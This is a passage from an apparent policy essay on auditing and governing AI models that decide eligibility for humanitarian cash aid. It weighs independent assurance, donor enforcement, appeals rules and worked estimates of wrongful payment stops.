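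SAFE AI is a voluntary framework that agencies apply to themselves. It creates no binding duties and offers no certification. Version 1.2 replaced the May version in August 2026, and in early December CDAC Network's *SAFE AI* page still described independent assurance as the "next step". The page lists no completed audits and no organisations that have adopted the framework. *SAFE AI Framework*, by McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, invites organisations to adopt it but doesn't name any that have. Some may be using it without announcing it, and seven months is a short time for a large agency to change its procurement.

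### Who would check the agency, and who would pay

*Independent assurance* means that a body separate from both the provider and the operator checks a system against an external standard. McElhinney and colleagues' earlier briefing cites aircraft certification and drug safety, where credibility depends on separating the people who check a product from those who make it.

Regulators in both fields also have the power to withhold approval. An airline can't carry passengers in a type of aircraft that the authorities haven't certified, and a company usually can't sell a new medicine until a regulator has reviewed the trials. An auditor of humanitarian AI would have no such power unless a law, a contract or a donor provided it.

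The products differ too. An aircraft flies much the same way in Kenya as in Germany, but a model that matches names well on one register may fail on another where clerks put the family name first. An auditor would therefore have to test each programme, and test it again after major updates, so the cost of auditing would recur.

Even aviation hasn't always kept the regulator separate from the manufacturer. The US regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

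In aid, the organizations with money at stake all have a reason to want the system to run. The provider wants to keep its contract, the agency wants to save staff time, and the donor wants to report that its money reached more people. If agencies chose and paid their own auditors, an auditor who failed too many systems would soon lose clients.

A levy would weaken this incentive. Donors could pay a fixed share of every cash grant into a common fund, which would choose the auditor. Suppose the cash programme pays 100,000 households $100 a month, or $120 million a year. A levy of 0.1% would raise $120,000, as much as a year's aid for 100 households. The hurried review leaves 1,284 families wrongly without aid. If they would otherwise go without it for a year, an audit that got about 8% of them reinstated at once would restore as much aid as it cost. CDAC Network has a similar plan for a shared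 assurance body that would be free for organisations in the Global South and cheaper for others than commissioning their own audits.

Donors are also the most realistic enforcers. McElhinney and colleagues want donors to ask for evidence at five points, from the proposal to the final evaluation, and to base their demands on the system's risk, not the size of the grant. They say donors may require an agency to shut a system down as a condition of further funding. But the pooled funds that donors use to support many local organisations currently carry no conditions on AI.

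A donor that withdraws a whole grant also harms the families it wants to protect. It could instead keep funding the payments but forbid the agency from stopping any more of them based on the model until the agency passes an audit. Donors may still be lenient, because their own auditors tend to look for money paid to the wrong people and not for people wrongly left unpaid. The assurance body should therefore publish both kinds of error. It should also let affected people request an audit and sit on its board, because they are the only party with a strong interest in finding payments that were wrongly stopped.

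Assurance could also repeat the problem Green describes, because an agency could hide behind a certificate as it now hides behind a reviewer. McElhinney and colleagues see it as an advantage that, after a failure, people would ask an agency "Did you follow the standard?" instead of "Why did you do this?" This would be fairer to an agency that took reasonable care, but the family without food is also entitled to know why the agency acted as it did. A certificate should at least state how many wrongful stops the auditor found and how many the reviewers had missed.

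### A rule against deployment, and its cost

As discussed in the section on appeals, Vinck and Pham think AI should not determine access to aid unless people have a meaningful appeal and staff can reverse the result. For humanitarian AI in general, they say systems without real safeguards should "in most cases" not be used, a qualifier they don't attach to their rule on access to aid.

The rule puts the burden on the agency, which is best able to carry it because before deployment it can still change the contract, hire staff for an appeals desk or choose another method. Families need the appeal most after deployment, when they have the least power to demand one. The rule is also easier to check than a duty to provide "effective" oversight. An agency without an appeals process clearly fails it, although an agency with a process that hardly anyone can use might claim to pass.

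The argument against the rule is that refusing a useful system can also lead to deaths. Annan, of the International Rescue Committee, writes that almost 260 million people need assistance, and expects hundreds of thousands, if not millions, of preventable deaths by 2030 as governments cut aid. The IRC is working on a tool that uses satellite images to find children missing from census records, so that health workers can vaccinate them. Annan says it could reduce the cost per child by 25%. Health workers could then vaccinate a third more children on the same budget. These are projections, and pilots in Somalia had not begun when Annan wrote in October 2026.

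Annan defends the use of AI in aid generally, with human checks, but does not defend eligibility decisions without appeals. The vaccination tool adds children to a list. If it misses a child who was never in the census, that child is probably no worse off than before. The model in the cash programme, however, removes families who already receive aid. One can accept Annan's argument for the vaccination tool and still apply Vinck and Pham's rule to the cash programme's model.

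The argument has more force if the only alternative to the model is a worse human process. Suppose the agency has to remove 10,000 households, and the provider's platform can't restore a household once a stop takes effect. The agency can use the model without appeals, in which case 1,284 families wrongly lose a year's aid. Or it can have staff choose the households by hand and contact everyone they remove. As in the earlier outreach example, 24% of the wrongly removed families then win their appeals, and they get their aid back after two months. The average wrongful stop lasts

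0.24 × 2 + 0.76 × 12 = 9.6 months

| Option | Wrongful stops | Average length | Household-months of aid lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, no appeals | 1,284 | 12 months | about 15,400 |
| Staff wrong in 15% of cases, with appeals | 1,500 | 9.6 months | 14,400 |
| Staff wrong in 25% of cases, with appeals | 2,500 | 9.6 months | 24,000 |

Refusing the model does less harm than using it only if staff are wrong in fewer than about 16% of cases. If the agency also saves $300,000 in wages by using the model and spends it on 3,000 household-months of aid, the threshold falls to about 13%. So the agency can't know how much harm refusal does until it has measured how often its existing process wrongly excludes people. Vinck and Pham give no such figure, and the pass rates Annan reports are for a chatbot's answers.

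How far the agency can undo a mistake also matters. If families have savings or another source of food, a few months of errors may be tolerable while the agency compares the two methods. If they have neither, an appeal that takes two months is barely meaningful, and the agency should keep paying people until it has heard their appeals.

Finally, the agency needs to know how many people the system wrongly excludes and who they are. A model may do more harm than clerks who make the same number of separate mistakes, because it can exclude the same 600 families from one camp in every round. If those families share a language or ethnic group, the agency may also appear to have taken sides in a conflict.

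The agency running the cash programme could also let the model choose whom to phone, and stop no payment until someone has spoken to the family. The ten reviewers would need a little over 14 weeks to make the calls. Households that no longer qualify would keep their money for an average of seven weeks longer, or about 13,700 household-months of needless payments in total. Using the model without appeals would deprive families who do qualify of about 15,400 household-months of aid. If a month of wrongly lost aid does even slightly more harm than a month of needless payment, phoning first is better, as long as the reduction in harm justifies the reviewers' wages. Phoning first also follows Vinck and Pham's rule, because the model no longer determines who gets aid.

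In a sudden emergency there may be no time for calls or a working appeal. Taken literally, the rule would stop an agency from using an AI flood forecast to send families $53 before the water arrives. An exception makes sense for aid that people would not otherwise receive. The exception should expire, for example 30 days after the first payment, so that the agency has to set up an appeal before using the same system to choose who gets the next round.
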